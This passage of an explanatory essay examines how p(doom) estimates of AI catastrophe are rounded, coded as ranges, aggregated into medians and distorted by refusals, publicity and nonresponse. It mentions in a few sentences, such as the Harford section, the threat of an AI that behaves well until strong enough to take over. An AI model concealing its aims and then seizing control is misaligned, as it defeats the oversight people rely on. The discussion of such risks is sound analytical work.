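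Wikipedia's table has three entries of exactly 50%, a figure that can also mean "no idea". Paul Christiano didn't mean it that way, since his 50% is close to the 46% he reached by adding up separate estimates. Geoffrey Irving's is less clear, because according to the footnote it reflects his personal uncertainty. Emad Mostaque, a co-founder of the AI company Stability AI, simply posted that his p(doom) was 50%. Hinton may be a fourth case. PauseAI quotes him as saying "Kinda 50-50" on whether humanity gets a good outcome, which sounds noncommittal, but he has also said that his own impression of the risk is above 50%.

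### Rounded numbers

Kucharski's participants could enter any percentage, but more than half of their answers were multiples of 10 and almost a third ended in 5. One person in five rounded every answer. In the p(doom) table, 15 of the 16 single numbers are also multiples of 5. The exception is Vitalik Buterin's 12%.

Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, proposed treating a rounded answer as a range. An answer of 10% means anything from 5% to 15% if the person rounds to the nearest 10, and an answer of 5% means 2.5% to 7.5% if they round to the nearest 5. Two researchers who both believe 6% could answer 5% and 10% because they round differently. That difference is as large as the gap between the medians for two of the AI Impacts questions.

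This method requires knowing how each person rounds, which researchers infer from that person's other answers. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) uses about 107 answers per person from a long-running American survey of older people. For example, someone who answered 5, 85, 30 and 60 to four questions about money seems to round to multiples of 5 near the ends of the scale and multiples of 10 in the middle. Researchers would therefore read their 5% as 2.5% to 7.5% and their 30% as 25% to 35%. About half of the respondents were more precise near 0 and 100 than in the middle, and only about one in twenty did the reverse.

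That is slightly encouraging for p(doom), since so many answers are below 25%. But the dementia study found that people who had an exact probability in mind tended to overstate it in their first answer if it was very small. A list of statements usually has one figure per person, so a compiler can't tell who rounds to multiples of 5 and who rounds to multiples of 10. The AI Impacts survey asked each participant for several percentages, so someone with the raw answers could try the method there.

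### A lowest and a highest value for every answer

The same idea works for ranges, bounds and words. Instead of one number, the compiler enters two, the lowest and the highest probability consistent with what the person said:

| Answer | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| "20%" | 20% | 20% |
| "10% to 25%" | 10% | 25% |
| "more than 10%" | 10% | 100% |
| "less than 1%" | 0% | 1% |
| "big enough to take seriously" | 0% | 100% |

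Interval coding records each estimate as a lower and an upper bound, in two columns. A third column should hold the speaker's exact words, and a fourth should show whether the speaker or the compiler chose the numbers.

Compilers more often take the midpoint, which is simple but assigns people estimates they never gave. Three people in Wikipedia's table have a range of 5% to 50%, so each is recorded at 27.5%. Jan Leike's 10% to 90% becomes 50%, the same as Mostaque's estimate. Applied consistently, the rule would also convert Altman's ">0%" to 50%, which nobody would accept, so compilers tend to make an exception and drop his answer.

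Someone who compares small risks by ratio might prefer the geometric midpoint, which is the square root of the product of the two ends. For 5% to 50% that is about 16%, roughly three times the low end and a third of the high end. A reader can't tell from the answer which midpoint is right, or whether the speaker had any middle value in mind.

With two values per person, the compiler can calculate one median from the low ends and another from the high ends. If each person's true estimate lies within their range, the median of the true estimates must lie between these two results, because raising one person's answer can never lower the median. But some estimates may fall outside their ranges. In the dementia study, a sizeable share of the people who gave a range excluded their own first answer from it.

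In 1976 the statistician Bruce Turnbull published a method, now called the Turnbull estimator, that produces a single result without replacing ranges with their midpoints. Suppose four people say 5%, 20%, 20% and 60%, and a fifth says 10% to 90%. The estimator divides the fifth person's one vote among the values inside the range, in proportion to the votes each value already has. Two thirds of it goes to 20%, which has two votes, and one third to 60%, which has one. When many ranges overlap, a computer repeats the division until the shares stop changing.

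The weakness of the split is its assumption that people who give ranges think like the people who give exact figures inside those ranges. The estimator divides an answer of 0% to 100% across the whole list, which changes nothing, so the result is the same as if the compiler had deleted Altman and Hassabis.

### The median of the 39 entries

The calculations below use Wikipedia's table as it stood on 5 December 2026, including the entries that fail the checks in the previous section. Hinton's estimate counts as 10% to 20%. A bound counts as its stated number, so ">10%" becomes 10%, unless the table shows otherwise.

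| Coding rule | Entries used | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest value of every answer | 39 | 10% |
| Turnbull estimator | 39 | 15% |
| Geometric midpoints, ">0%" dropped | 37 | 16% |
| Single numbers only | 16 | 17.5% |
| Midpoints, ">0%" counted as 0% | 39 | 17.5% |
| Midpoints, ">0%" dropped | 37 | 20% |
| Midpoints for everything, including bounds | 39 | 27.5% |
| Highest value of every answer | 39 | 50% |

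The usual method takes the midpoint of each range, drops the two ">0%" entries, and gives a median of 20%, which is Bengio's answer. Changing a single row can shift this figure. The method counts Hubinger's "more than 10%" as 10%, but counting it as 55%, the midpoint between 10% and 100%, raises the median to 27.5%. Replacing Hinton's 10% to 20% with his own impression of more than 50% has the same effect. Treating Irving's and Mostaque's 50% answers as "don't know" and leaving them out lowers the median to 17.5%.

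The Turnbull estimate is lower than the midpoint estimate mainly because the two methods treat wide ranges differently. The midpoint method counts the three people who answered "5% to 50%" as 27.5%, which is above the median. The Turnbull estimator assigns most of their weight to values between 5% and 20%, where many other answers fall.

The range from 10% to 50% is the only result in the table that doesn't depend on a guess about what people meant. It isn't a margin of error, and it doesn't account for people who refused to answer. The top end would drop from 50% to 25% if just two of the three people who said 5% to 50% had said 5% to 25% instead. The two ">0%" entries don't make the range wider, since removing them leaves both ends unchanged.

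### Zeros on a logarithmic scale

P(doom) estimates differ by such large factors that analysts often plot them on a logarithmic scale, where each step is ten times the last. This scale shows the difference between 0.001% and 1%, which would be too small to see on an ordinary chart. But it can't show an estimate of zero, because repeatedly dividing by ten never reaches zero.

One analyst plotted the probabilities that the tournament's 88 superforecasters gave for human extinction from AI by 2100. The highest was 100 billion times the lowest one above zero, and some were exactly zero. He drew the zeros at one in a quadrillion so that they would appear on the chart, but left them out of the standard deviation, which he noted may therefore understate the disagreement. Some of the forecasters who answered zero may have thought extinction impossible, and others may have rounded down.

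Wikipedia's table has two zeros, Andreessen's and Booch's. With the usual midpoints, the geometric mean of the other 35 usable entries is about 19%. Including the two zeros as one in a million lowers it to 10%, and including them as one in a quadrillion lowers it to 3%. The median stays at 20% whichever tiny number the compiler picks, but it rises to 27.5% if the compiler drops the zeros because they can't be plotted on the chart.

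## Who refuses to give a number, and why

Sam Altman's refusal is the best documented one by a company leader. On 30 July 2026, a reporter stopped him on Capitol Hill and asked for the percentage chance that AI would wipe out humanity. According to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026), he called the odds "very low" but wouldn't give a number or a range. When the reporter pressed him, he said that anyone willing to put an exact number on doomsday must be better than he was at statistics, or at predicting the future. Four months later, Wikipedia's table didn't include this exchange, and his row still showed the ">0%" that an editor had entered for an October 2025 interview.

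Altman has given the same reason in writing. *'P(doom)' Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (Wright, 2026) quotes a post in which Altman accepts that the chance isn't zero but says he has "never known how to put an exact number on p(doom)". That justifies declining to give a figure as exact as 3.7%, but not refusing to give a range, which is what people use when they can't be exact. "Very low" is also already an estimate, since someone with no idea of the odds couldn't know that they were low.

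Sam Altman's remarks about AI risk don't contradict each other. In January 2023 he described the bad case as "lights-out for all of us" (Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both*), but he was describing how bad the outcome would be, not how likely. Someone who privately put the risk at 1% could honestly call it both "very low" and "big enough to take seriously".

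Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, told an interviewer that he declined to give a number "because I am not particularly confident in my answer". He added that routinely asking people for quick guesses makes the guesses seem more important than they are. The forum post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reprints his reply. Nanda seems to have a number that he doesn't want to publish, whereas Altman says he has none. An anonymous survey might get an answer from Nanda, but not from Altman if he is being frank.

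### Objections from people who expect the worst

Wikipedia's table lists Eliezer Yudkowsky at more than 95%, but he wishes people would stop using p(doom) and gave five reasons in a thread on X. He compared it to "AI timelines", people's guesses about when advanced AI will arrive, and said he had spent two decades telling people to stop trading those at parties.

Two of the reasons concern what a single number leaves out. Yudkowsky wants estimates that depend on what people do about the risk, and he points out that two people with the same number may have very different ideas of how things will go. He is right about both, but interviewers can address this by asking for several conditional numbers and an explanation. Paul Christiano did this when he gave one probability of a takeover given the efforts he expects people to make to prevent it, and a much higher one if they make none.

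Yudkowsky's next reason is that a person's sense of the risk is at best a rough feeling about log-odds, and that forcing it into a number may distort the person's thinking. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds (a probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1), so multiplying the odds by nine always adds the same amount. If someone's odds could be wrong by a factor of nine in either direction, a best guess of 50% means a range of 10% to 90%, which is too wide to be much use. A best guess of 99% means a range of only about 92% to 99.9%. The objection is therefore strongest for people in the middle of the scale and weakest for Yudkowsky himself, whose answer would be very high anywhere in his range.

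The post argued that numbers make it harder to think, but one commenter replied that they at least let people check whether their beliefs are consistent. In the AI Impacts survey, for example, one group gave a 10% chance of losing control of AI, while another gave a 5% chance of catastrophe from AI of any kind. Readers can see that these answers don't fit together, which would have been hard to notice if the groups had answered "unlikely" and "quite unlikely".

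Yudkowsky also objects that most people haven't been trained to give calibrated probabilities, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. This is a reason to give untrained people's figures less weight, but not to prefer words, because someone who can't judge 10% can't judge "very unlikely" either. The objection is also awkward for Yudkowsky because he thinks extinction is likely. Superforecasters, who have the best calibration records, gave a median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100.

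Finally, he says that people treat p(doom) as "some sort of weird astrological sign", a marker of identity that makes it harder to think about the underlying questions without pressure. This seems true at parties and on X. It matters less in an anonymous survey, where nobody can show off their answer.

Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy that they think would prevent extinction. Commenters asked whose policy he meant, and whether "prevent" meant cutting the risk to 10%, 1% or zero. Nobody can answer without choosing a level of risk, so the question still involves the kind of probability he wanted to avoid. It may start a better conversation, though. One commenter had argued fruitlessly with someone about the value of free speech, but they quickly agreed once they discussed specific rules for social media. However, a compiler can't summarize policy proposals with a median,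 as they could with probabilities.

The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies Yudkowsky's book, also objects to the effect of publishing these figures, and calls a single probability "defeatist". If most people with high figures think the world could prevent a catastrophe but won't, and everyone else takes them to mean that it can't, the figures may discourage efforts that would have worked. The website offers no evidence that this happens, and politicians started asking for action in the week after Evan Hubinger's post, which suggests the opposite.

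They also complain that people in Silicon Valley trade p(doom) figures "a bit like baseball cards", and argue that anyone paying attention would find even 5% extremely alarming. On this view, the difference between 5% and 50% doesn't matter, because either would justify shutting down the field. That is a reasonable argument against worrying about precision, but it still depends on a rough number, since the conclusion wouldn't follow as easily from Yann LeCun's "less than 0.01%".

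### Objections from people who see no evidence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, on the opposite side of the debate, also reject the numbers. Shendruk quotes their argument that forecasters of AI catastrophe "aren’t drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. She contrasts these forecasts with estimates of the chance of rain or of dying in a plane crash, which rest on physics and long records. She concludes that the experts' estimates are baseless and that combining them produces another baseless number.

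If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, their argument counts against low figures as much as high ones, and Marc Andreessen has no more evidence for 0% than Hubinger has for "more than 10%". Someone who accepts the argument should call the risk unknown, which is much more worrying than calling it small.

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) argues that journalists and the public take "10%" from an alignment lead to be an expert estimate based on data, when it is a personal belief. Epidemiologists in the COVID debates had earlier outbreaks to compare, but there is no earlier case of an AI causing an extinction. He also notes that Hubinger left college only in 2019. This last point is weak, because Geoffrey Hinton has worked on neural networks for decades and gives a similar figure.

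Gold says AI poses serious risks and that people should warn the public about them without giving a number. But listeners will supply their own numbers. Even Sherman Kent's colleagues, who had jointly approved the phrase "serious possibility", gave it probabilities ranging from 20% to 80%. A warning in words is based on no more evidence than one with a percentage, and it is harder to challenge.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and journalist Tim Harford (2026) points out that p(doom) estimates are hard to check. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by having them define an event, set a deadline and wait. Harford calls this "not wholly satisfactory" if the event is the death of everyone.

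The only feedback forecasters can get on p(doom) favours low numbers, which is worse than no feedback. The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. If humanity survives the decade, a 10% forecast of extinction scores 0.01 and a 0.1% forecast scores 0.000001. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to calculate the scores, so a forecaster who cared only about their record would always say zero.

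Harford describes one way around this. In a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, AI systems forecast disasters of many sizes, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. People can check the forecasts of smaller disasters, and a forecaster's record on those might help them judge how far to trust its forecasts of larger ones. The systems put the chance of AI killing about a tenth of humanity at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. This approach partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, provided that large disasters have the same causes as small ones. It would be of little use for estimating the risk from an AI that behaved well until it was strong enough to take over, the case that worries Yudkowsky most.

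### Hinton's figure and Hinton's doubt

Some people give a number while doubting that anyone can estimate it well. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a p(doom) of 10% was "not unreasonable", but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Harford quotes both remarks. Zeteo, citing what seems to be the same interview, on *Newsnight* the day after Coxon's resignation, reports only that Hinton found 10% reasonable.

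Hinton can consistently call 10% "not unreasonable" and believe that nobody has a good method for estimating the risk, because the phrase means that he wouldn't dismiss someone who gave that number. Shane Legg did much the same in 2011 with his range of 5% to 50%.

Hinton and Altman both say that nobody can work out the probability. Yet Hinton counts as a forecaster because he gives a range of 10% to 20% anyway, while Altman gives no number and is left out of any median. Their willingness to guess publicly may depend on temperament, or on whether the speaker still runs an AI company.

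### Two replies to the refusers

The forum post about Yudkowsky's thread shares many of his doubts but still argues that people should give ranges rather than say "probably not" or "very unlikely", because people mean different things by those words. The studies of probability words in the previous section strongly support this. Giving a range also doesn't require pretending to be precise. Someone who says "somewhere between 2% and 30%" admits to knowing very little but still rules out both Andreessen's view and Yudkowsky's.

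Another reply is that people who make decisions about AI act on a probability whether or not they state it. One commenter thought it would be "crazy" to discuss the risk of an AI takeover without ever giving a bottom-line estimate. For example, if someone considers a catastrophe 99 times as bad as success is good, going ahead makes sense to them only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1%, because at exactly 1% the expected loss equals the expected gain.

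Altman wouldn't give a range in July, but by September he had made a statement that implies an upper bound. *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?* (Shontell, 2026) reports that, a few days after Hubinger's post, he said a 10% risk of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade would be unacceptable, and that OpenAI had not taken such a risk and never would. If he meant it, he puts the risk from OpenAI's own work below 10% for this decade.

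Altman could be under that ceiling and still believe that there is a 15% risk from all AI companies together, or a 30% risk by 2050. We can infer even less from other executives' decisions. Someone who expects rivals to build superintelligence anyway might see a 30% risk whether or not their own company stops, and so carry on. Wright describes this as the industry's usual justification: superintelligence is coming, and only we can steer it. The decision depends on how much the company changes the risk, so it is compatible with almost any estimate of the total.

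People who have to act need some estimate, however crude, and those who refuse to give a number have no good answer to that argument. But they can keep their estimate private, and a compiler who tries to infer it from their behaviour will usually get a loose bound that depends on assuming they mean what they say.

### Whether the number is a good place to start

Harford's main complaint is that even an accurate p(doom) of 10% wouldn't help a government work out what to guard against. He describes planners at a large maker of mainframe computers who carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Even a perfect forecast wouldn't have helped, because they hadn't asked whether the computing would happen on mainframes or on laptops and game consoles. Harford doubts that a "ritual exchange" of p(doom) figures is a good way to start a conversation about regulating AI.

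Yudkowsky is probably right that a discussion shouldn't start with a number, because the number tends to take over. One contributor to the same debate leaves numbers out of forum posts because about half of the replies would be about them. But this is an objection to the order of questions, and Yudkowsky allows that the underlying questions ought to add up to a guess "at the very end". Joseph Carlsmith went through his six steps before multiplying their probabilities, and readers can argue with any of the steps.

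A related complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from harm that is already happening. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. That may be true of the news, but the researchers in the AI Impacts survey considered both extinction and present harms, and worried most about false information.

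### What a refusal reveals

People who object to giving a number hold views across the full range of risk. Yudkowsky thinks disaster is nearly certain, and Altman calls the odds very low. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI sounded worried, while Thomas Dietterich declined to answer the AI Impacts survey because he found it too focused on doom. A compiler couldn't tell how likely each of the four thinks disaster is just from knowing that they objected or declined.

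Even if refusal were linked to belief, it would be weak evidence of what someone believes. Suppose half of all researchers are worried about extinction, and that 20% of the worried and 40% of the others refuse to give a number. A third of the refusers would still be worried. Nobody has measured the real rates, so a compiler can't be sure which group refuses more often. The reason someone gives for refusing is more informative than the refusal, and so is anything else they say about the risk, such as Altman's "very low".

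### Incentives and the press

Jacob Coxon's claim that many senior people in AI "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" is plausible, and company leaders have clear reasons to do it. A leader who gives a high figure is likely to be asked why they are building AI at all. Wright adds that AI companies gain nothing if they frighten people into boycotting their products. Altman told Fortune that a 10% risk was unacceptable, so he could hardly announce a p(doom) of 15% for OpenAI's work without condemning his own company.

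There are also reasons to exaggerate. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, accuses Silicon Valley of "doom trolling", and some sceptics think the warnings are meant to make the technology look awe-inspiring, and the companies more valuable, before Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares. Harford adds that people often make predictions for attention or reputation. He retells a story about Louis XI of France, who planned to execute his astrologer and asked the man to predict his own death. The astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king, which gave Louis a reason to keep him alive.

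Anthropic's Drake Thomas rejected the marketing theory. He wrote that he would give up his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Zeteo's writers asked whether these employees would really give up their equity once the company went public. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, reports that Altman made a similar promise to defy investors if he had to pause development, and that he called OpenAI's share sale "ill-timed" and postponed it until 2027. The delay is better evidence than either promise because it may cost OpenAI money, though a company might also delay a sale for ordinary financial reasons.

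Softening is hard to detect in practice, and Hubinger is an example. According to Wright, he had put his "chance of existential risk from AI" at around 80% before his post about a risk of more than 10%. He may have picked a cautious floor for a large audience, but one would have to ask him to find out. The two figures are compatible, because 80% is more than 10%, the earlier figure had no ten-year limit, and existential risk includes futures in which people survive.

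### Whether anonymity raises the figures

If people soften their public statements, anonymous surveys should produce higher figures than lists of named people's estimates. Forum users debated this in 2021 after Rob Bensinger's anonymous survey of safety researchers, in which the median answer to one of the two questions was 30%. Bensinger thought someone who calls a risk small but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a crackpot. He added that people with high estimates may fear causing a panic, or may not want the work of defending an unusual view.

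Another forum user noticed the effect in their own conversations. Twice, they gave unusually low probabilities of advanced AI arriving within ten years to people they expected to put off, and realised it only afterwards. They even felt uneasy giving their real figures in a 2020 survey they believed was anonymous.

But Michael Aird, who had built the 2020 database of named estimates, replied that the data didn't fit the theory very well. Three earlier anonymous surveys had all produced clearly lower figures than Bensinger's. In the same discussion, an organiser of the 2020 survey, which covered much of the same community, reported a median of 10%. Both surveys were anonymous, so anonymity can't explain why Bensinger's median was three times as high.

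Other differences between the two surveys might explain the gap in their estimates. About 19% of the people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where estimates are very high, compared with 2% in the other survey. The other survey also had people choose from a list of answers, with fourteen below 10% and only two above 90% (one of them 100%), which may have made low answers look normal. Differences this large hide any effect of anonymity.

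The published figures aren't enough to determine the direction of the overall bias. Company leaders seem somewhat more likely to understate their concern in public than to overstate it, since Coxon and Samuel Marks both describe more fear among senior staff than outsiders hear. But both men were alarmed themselves and were writing in the same week. For researchers in general, there isn't even that much evidence. Podcast invitations may push the published figures up while fear of sounding like a crackpot pushes them down.

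To test how publicity affects answers and refusals, a survey team could send one question to several hundred researchers and executives and tell a random half that it would publish their names. A higher median in the anonymous half would suggest that people give lower estimates in public, or that the more worried ones decline to answer if they will be named. To tell these apart, the team could first collect everyone's answers in confidence and then ask permission to publish them with names. It would still learn nothing about people who refused to answer even in confidence.

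## What leaving out refusals does to the median

Some people won't give a number even in confidence, and compilers nearly always leave them out of the median, often without mentioning that anyone refused.

### Why exclusion is the default

A compiler can't rank a refusal. Sam Altman's "very low", for example, doesn't show whether he belongs above or below Benjamin Mann of Anthropic, at 0% to 10%, or Elon Musk, at 10% to 20%. The compiler could enter 2% for Altman, but that would attribute the compiler's opinion to him, so leaving him out seems more honest.

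Multiple imputation is a respected statistical method for filling gaps in data. *Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of the Causal Effect Under Outcome-Independent MNAR Confounding* (2024) describes replacing each missing value with several plausible ones, based on the rest of the data, so that the result reflects the uncertainty. This is reasonable in an anonymous survey of thousands, but on a list of named people it would mean predicting Altman's p(doom) from the answers of a handful of other executives. Someone who has refused on camera to give a number can also fairly object to finding one beside his name.

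Survey teams exclude unusable answers too. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues dropped between 2 and 22 answers of "I don't understand" for each of the eleven possible problems they asked about. They were fairly generous about keeping answers that weren't plain numbers. They changed "<20" to 20, which kept the answer but set it at the respondent's upper limit.

A survey can also make refusal nearly impossible. Participants couldn't skip the question that asked them to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, so anyone who thought it was meaningless had to type percentages anyway or close the page. The 5% median for that question may therefore include answers from some people who would have refused if they could.

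Leaving people out affects a published range even more than a median. When the forum post about AI safety podcasts gave a range of 10% to 99%, a reader objected that this left out "many people that state a lower P(doom) or refuse to state a number". Adding low estimates, such as Yann LeCun's, could fix part of the problem. But a range can't include refusals, so the compiler can only report their number separately. The same reader disliked a remark that one philosopher's 10% to 20% was among the lowest estimates "in serious circles", because it implied that anyone with a lower figure wasn't serious.

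### What exclusion assumes

Leaving people out doesn't bias the median if they think like the people who answered. Statisticians sort missing data into three kinds by how far that is true, following a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin.

Data are *missing completely at random* if the gaps are unrelated to the people concerned or their opinions. AI Impacts created such gaps on purpose by randomly selecting who saw the question about the next 100 years. A spam filter that deleted one invitation in ten at random would also create them.

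Despite the name, answers that are *missing at random* follow a pattern. Whether someone answers depends on something the compiler knows about them, such as their employer, but among people with the same kind of employer it doesn't depend on their p(doom). Suppose company researchers answer less often than academics because press offices discourage it, and those who do answer give estimates similar to those their silent colleagues would give. The compiler can then correct the median by giving company researchers' answers more weight.

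Data are *missing not at random* if the chance that someone answers depends on what their answer would have been, even among otherwise similar people. Thomas Dietterich's refusal, which Scientific American reported, probably removed a low estimate in this way. An executive who privately believes 40% but keeps quiet to avoid headlines would remove a high one.

According to *Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis*, dropping incomplete cases gives unbiased estimates only if the data are missing completely at random. For a median, a slightly weaker condition is enough: the refusers must split evenly around it. If the published median is 10%, including ten refusers who privately think 0% and ten who think 90% wouldn't change it. Including twenty who all think 8% could lower it, even though 8% is close to the median.

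A compiler can't tell from the collected answers whether the people who refused would have answered similarly. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, calls the assumption that missing people resemble the rest "non-refutable", since only the missing answers could disprove it. Asking people why they refused is of limited help. AI Impacts points out that even refusals from people who "don't have time" may bias the result, because those people might have found the time if they had been more worried.

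### The lowest and highest possible median

In 1989 the economist Charles Manski worked out the lowest and highest results that missing people's answers could produce, without assuming anything about those people. His example, as Molinari retells it, was a study of how many homeless people have a home six months later, when researchers can find only some of them again. Suppose they find 80 out of 100 people, and 40 of those 80 have a home. If none of the missing 20 has one, the share for the whole group is 40%. If all of them do, it is 60%. The true share must lie between these worst-case bounds.

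The same reasoning works for a median. Suppose a compiler asks 100 people for their p(doom) and 20 refuse. The median of all 100 is roughly the 50th answer from the bottom. If the refusers all think 0%, they fill the bottom 20 places, so the 50th person overall is the 30th of the 80 who answered. That is the 37.5th percentile of the published answers (37.5% of them are at or below it). If the refusers all think 100%, they fill the top 20 places, so the 50th person overall is also the 50th of the 80, which is the 62.5th percentile.

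In general, if a share *r* of the people asked give no number, the median for everyone lies between these two quantiles of the numerical answers:

lowest: (0.5 − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

highest: 0.5 / (1 − *r*)

| Share giving no number | Lowest possible median | Highest possible median |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47th percentile | 53rd percentile |
| 10% | 44th | 56th |
| 20% | 37.5th | 62.5th |
| 33% | 25th | 75th |
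| 40% | 17th | 83rd |
| 50% or more | no useful limit | no useful limit |

If half the people are missing, the true median could be as low as zero or as high as the highest published answer. If more than half are missing, it could be as high as 100%. Asking more people doesn't narrow the range of possible medians unless a larger share of them answer. The range is as wide for 2,000 refusals out of 10,000 as for 20 out of 100.

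The row for one third is useful because many surveys publish the 25th and 75th percentiles. At the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, those were 14% and 50%. If about 30 people withheld consent to publication, alongside the 59 who gave it, the median for everyone who answered could be anywhere in that range. If only three withheld it, the bounds would be close to the published median of 25%. Readers could tell which case is closer to the truth if the organisers published how many people withheld consent.

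### Six company leaders

Six people in Wikipedia's table lead or co-founded Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Four of them gave ranges, whose midpoints are 17.5% for Dario Amodei, 27.5% for Shane Legg, 5% for Mann and 15% for Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI. The other two, Altman and Demis Hassabis, count as giving no number.

| Treatment of Altman and Hassabis | Values in order | Median |
|---|---|---|
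| Left out | 5, 15, 17.5, 27.5 | 16.25% |
| Both at 0% | 0, 0, 5, 15, 17.5, 27.5 | 10% |
| Both at 100% | 5, 15, 17.5, 27.5, 100, 100 | 22.5% |

Without Altman and Hassabis, who make up a third of the group, the median and the mean both happen to be 16.25%. Whatever their estimates are, the full group's median would lie between 10% and 22.5%, but its mean could be anywhere from 10.8%, if both were at 0%, to 44.2%, if both were at 100%.

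Altman has called the odds "very low", so 100% is an implausible value for him. If the phrase means 15% or less, the highest possible median falls from 22.5% to 16.25%, even with Hassabis still at 100%. The usual method, which leaves both men out, also gives 16.25%, so for this group it may overstate the median but can't understate it.

The bounds cover only the missing answers and depend on the four published answers being correct. Legg's answer dates from 2011, and leaving it out gives a median of 15% and bounds of 5% to 17.5%.

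### Adding ten refusers to Wikipedia's table

Nobody knows how many people have declined to give a number and are therefore missing from Wikipedia's table. Suppose there were ten, and an editor added them to the 39 people already listed. With each answer entered as a lowest and a highest value, the median for the original 39 was between 10% and 50%.

With 49 people, the median is the 25th value from the bottom. If all ten refusers think 0%, they fill the ten lowest places, so the median is the 15th of the 39 original low values, which is 5%. If they all think 100%, the median is the 25th of the original high values, which is 70%. Including the ten refusers therefore widens the median's possible range from 10%–50% to 5%–70%.

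Much of that width comes from vague answers. To see the effect of refusals alone, a compiler can use midpoints and drop Altman and Hassabis, which gives the usual median of 20% for 37 people. The next table adds ten refusers with extreme opinions and shows how the median changes with the number at each extreme.

| Refusers at 0% | Refusers at 100% | Median of all 47 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 12% |
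| 8 | 2 | 15% |
| 6 | 4 | 17.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% |
| 4 | 6 | 27.5% |
| 2 | 8 | 27.5% |
| 0 | 10 | 50% |

Almost all the refusers would have to fall on the same side of the median to move it to either end of this range. That seems unlikely, because the people known to object to giving a number include both Altman and Eliezer Yudkowsky. If at least two of the ten refusers fall on each side of it, the median stays between 15% and 27.5%. It moves further up than down because the table has few estimates between 20% and 50%, so a small change in rank there can change the percentage a lot.

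### When most people don't answer

The bounds are tight when they account only for participants who skipped a question, but useless when they have to account for people who never took part. In the AI Impacts survey, fewer than 3% of participants skipped the question about five outcomes, so the lowest possible median for all participants is still 5% and the highest is below 10%.

But among all the researchers with working addresses, 85% gave no answer to that question. With that many missing, the median for everyone could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Rob Bensinger's survey of safety researchers has the same problem, even though its response rate was much better, with replies from 44 of roughly 117 people. For AI Impacts to guarantee that the median was at least 5%, about 86% of the researchers would have had to answer, and email surveys of strangers don't get response rates that high.

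The bounds are more useful for a share than for a median. About 1,570 people, or 58% of those who answered, gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. They are 8.5% of everyone with a working address, so the true share is at least that high if they answered honestly, and it could be as high as 94%.

Election pollsters have an even worse version of this problem. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) examines a *New York Times*/Siena College poll from summer 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and interviewed 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4%. Of those interviewed, 49% chose Donald Trump, 41% chose Joe Biden, and 10% said they didn't know or refused to say. Analysts conventionally drop that 10%, which gives Trump 54.4% of the remaining answers, with a margin of error of 2.5 points.

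That margin covers only the chance variation in who gets called. Dominitz and Manski propose a "total margin of error" that also includes the largest bias nonresponse could cause. When they assume nothing about the people who didn't respond, their estimate for Trump is 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. That is almost exactly half of the 98.6% nonresponse rate, and interviewing more people at the same response rate would barely reduce the margin.

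The poll still contains information, because nobody thinks that everyone who ignored the call supported the same candidate. But the very large margin shows how much the usual result depends on an assumption about the people who didn't answer. The same is true of the 5% median from AI Impacts.

### Stating an assumption

A compiler can narrow the bounds by making and stating a modest assumption about the missing people. Dominitz and Manski try two assumptions on the election poll. If Trump's support among the people who didn't respond was between 30% and 70%, the margin falls from 49.3 points to 19.7. If his support among them was between 0 and 10 points lower than among respondents, the estimate becomes 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1 points, which is a near tie instead of the clear lead originally estimated from the same interviews.

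The effect of refusals on the AI Impacts median depends on how much more willing worried researchers were to respond. For every 58 people who gave at least 5%, 42 gave less. If the more worried group were 1.4 times as likely to respond, the two groups would be about the same size in the whole population. With any larger difference, the true median would be below 5%. The median would instead rise to 10% if people who gave less than 10% were about 1.6 times as likely to respond as everyone else.

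A ratio of 1.4 is plausible. When Grace and colleagues compared random samples of 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't, people who worked in industry were 61% as common among the respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as researchers in general. Employer and seniority may well affect whether someone opens an email about "the future of AI progress" more than opinions about extinction do. The median was unchanged among uninterested participants, which is evidence against a large bias from enthusiasts, but nobody has measured the ratio for p(doom) itself.

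Someone in an online discussion of the survey supposed that researchers who would give at least 10% were three times as likely to respond as the others. Their true share would then be about 17%, not 38%. A reader who finds that ratio implausible can substitute another and recalculate, but can't do so when a compiler leaves people out without saying so.

### Weighting the answers

Weighting means counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches the population. Suppose a newspaper asks 50 academics and 50 company researchers, and gets answers from 40 academics and only ten company researchers. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose everyone says either 5% or 20%:

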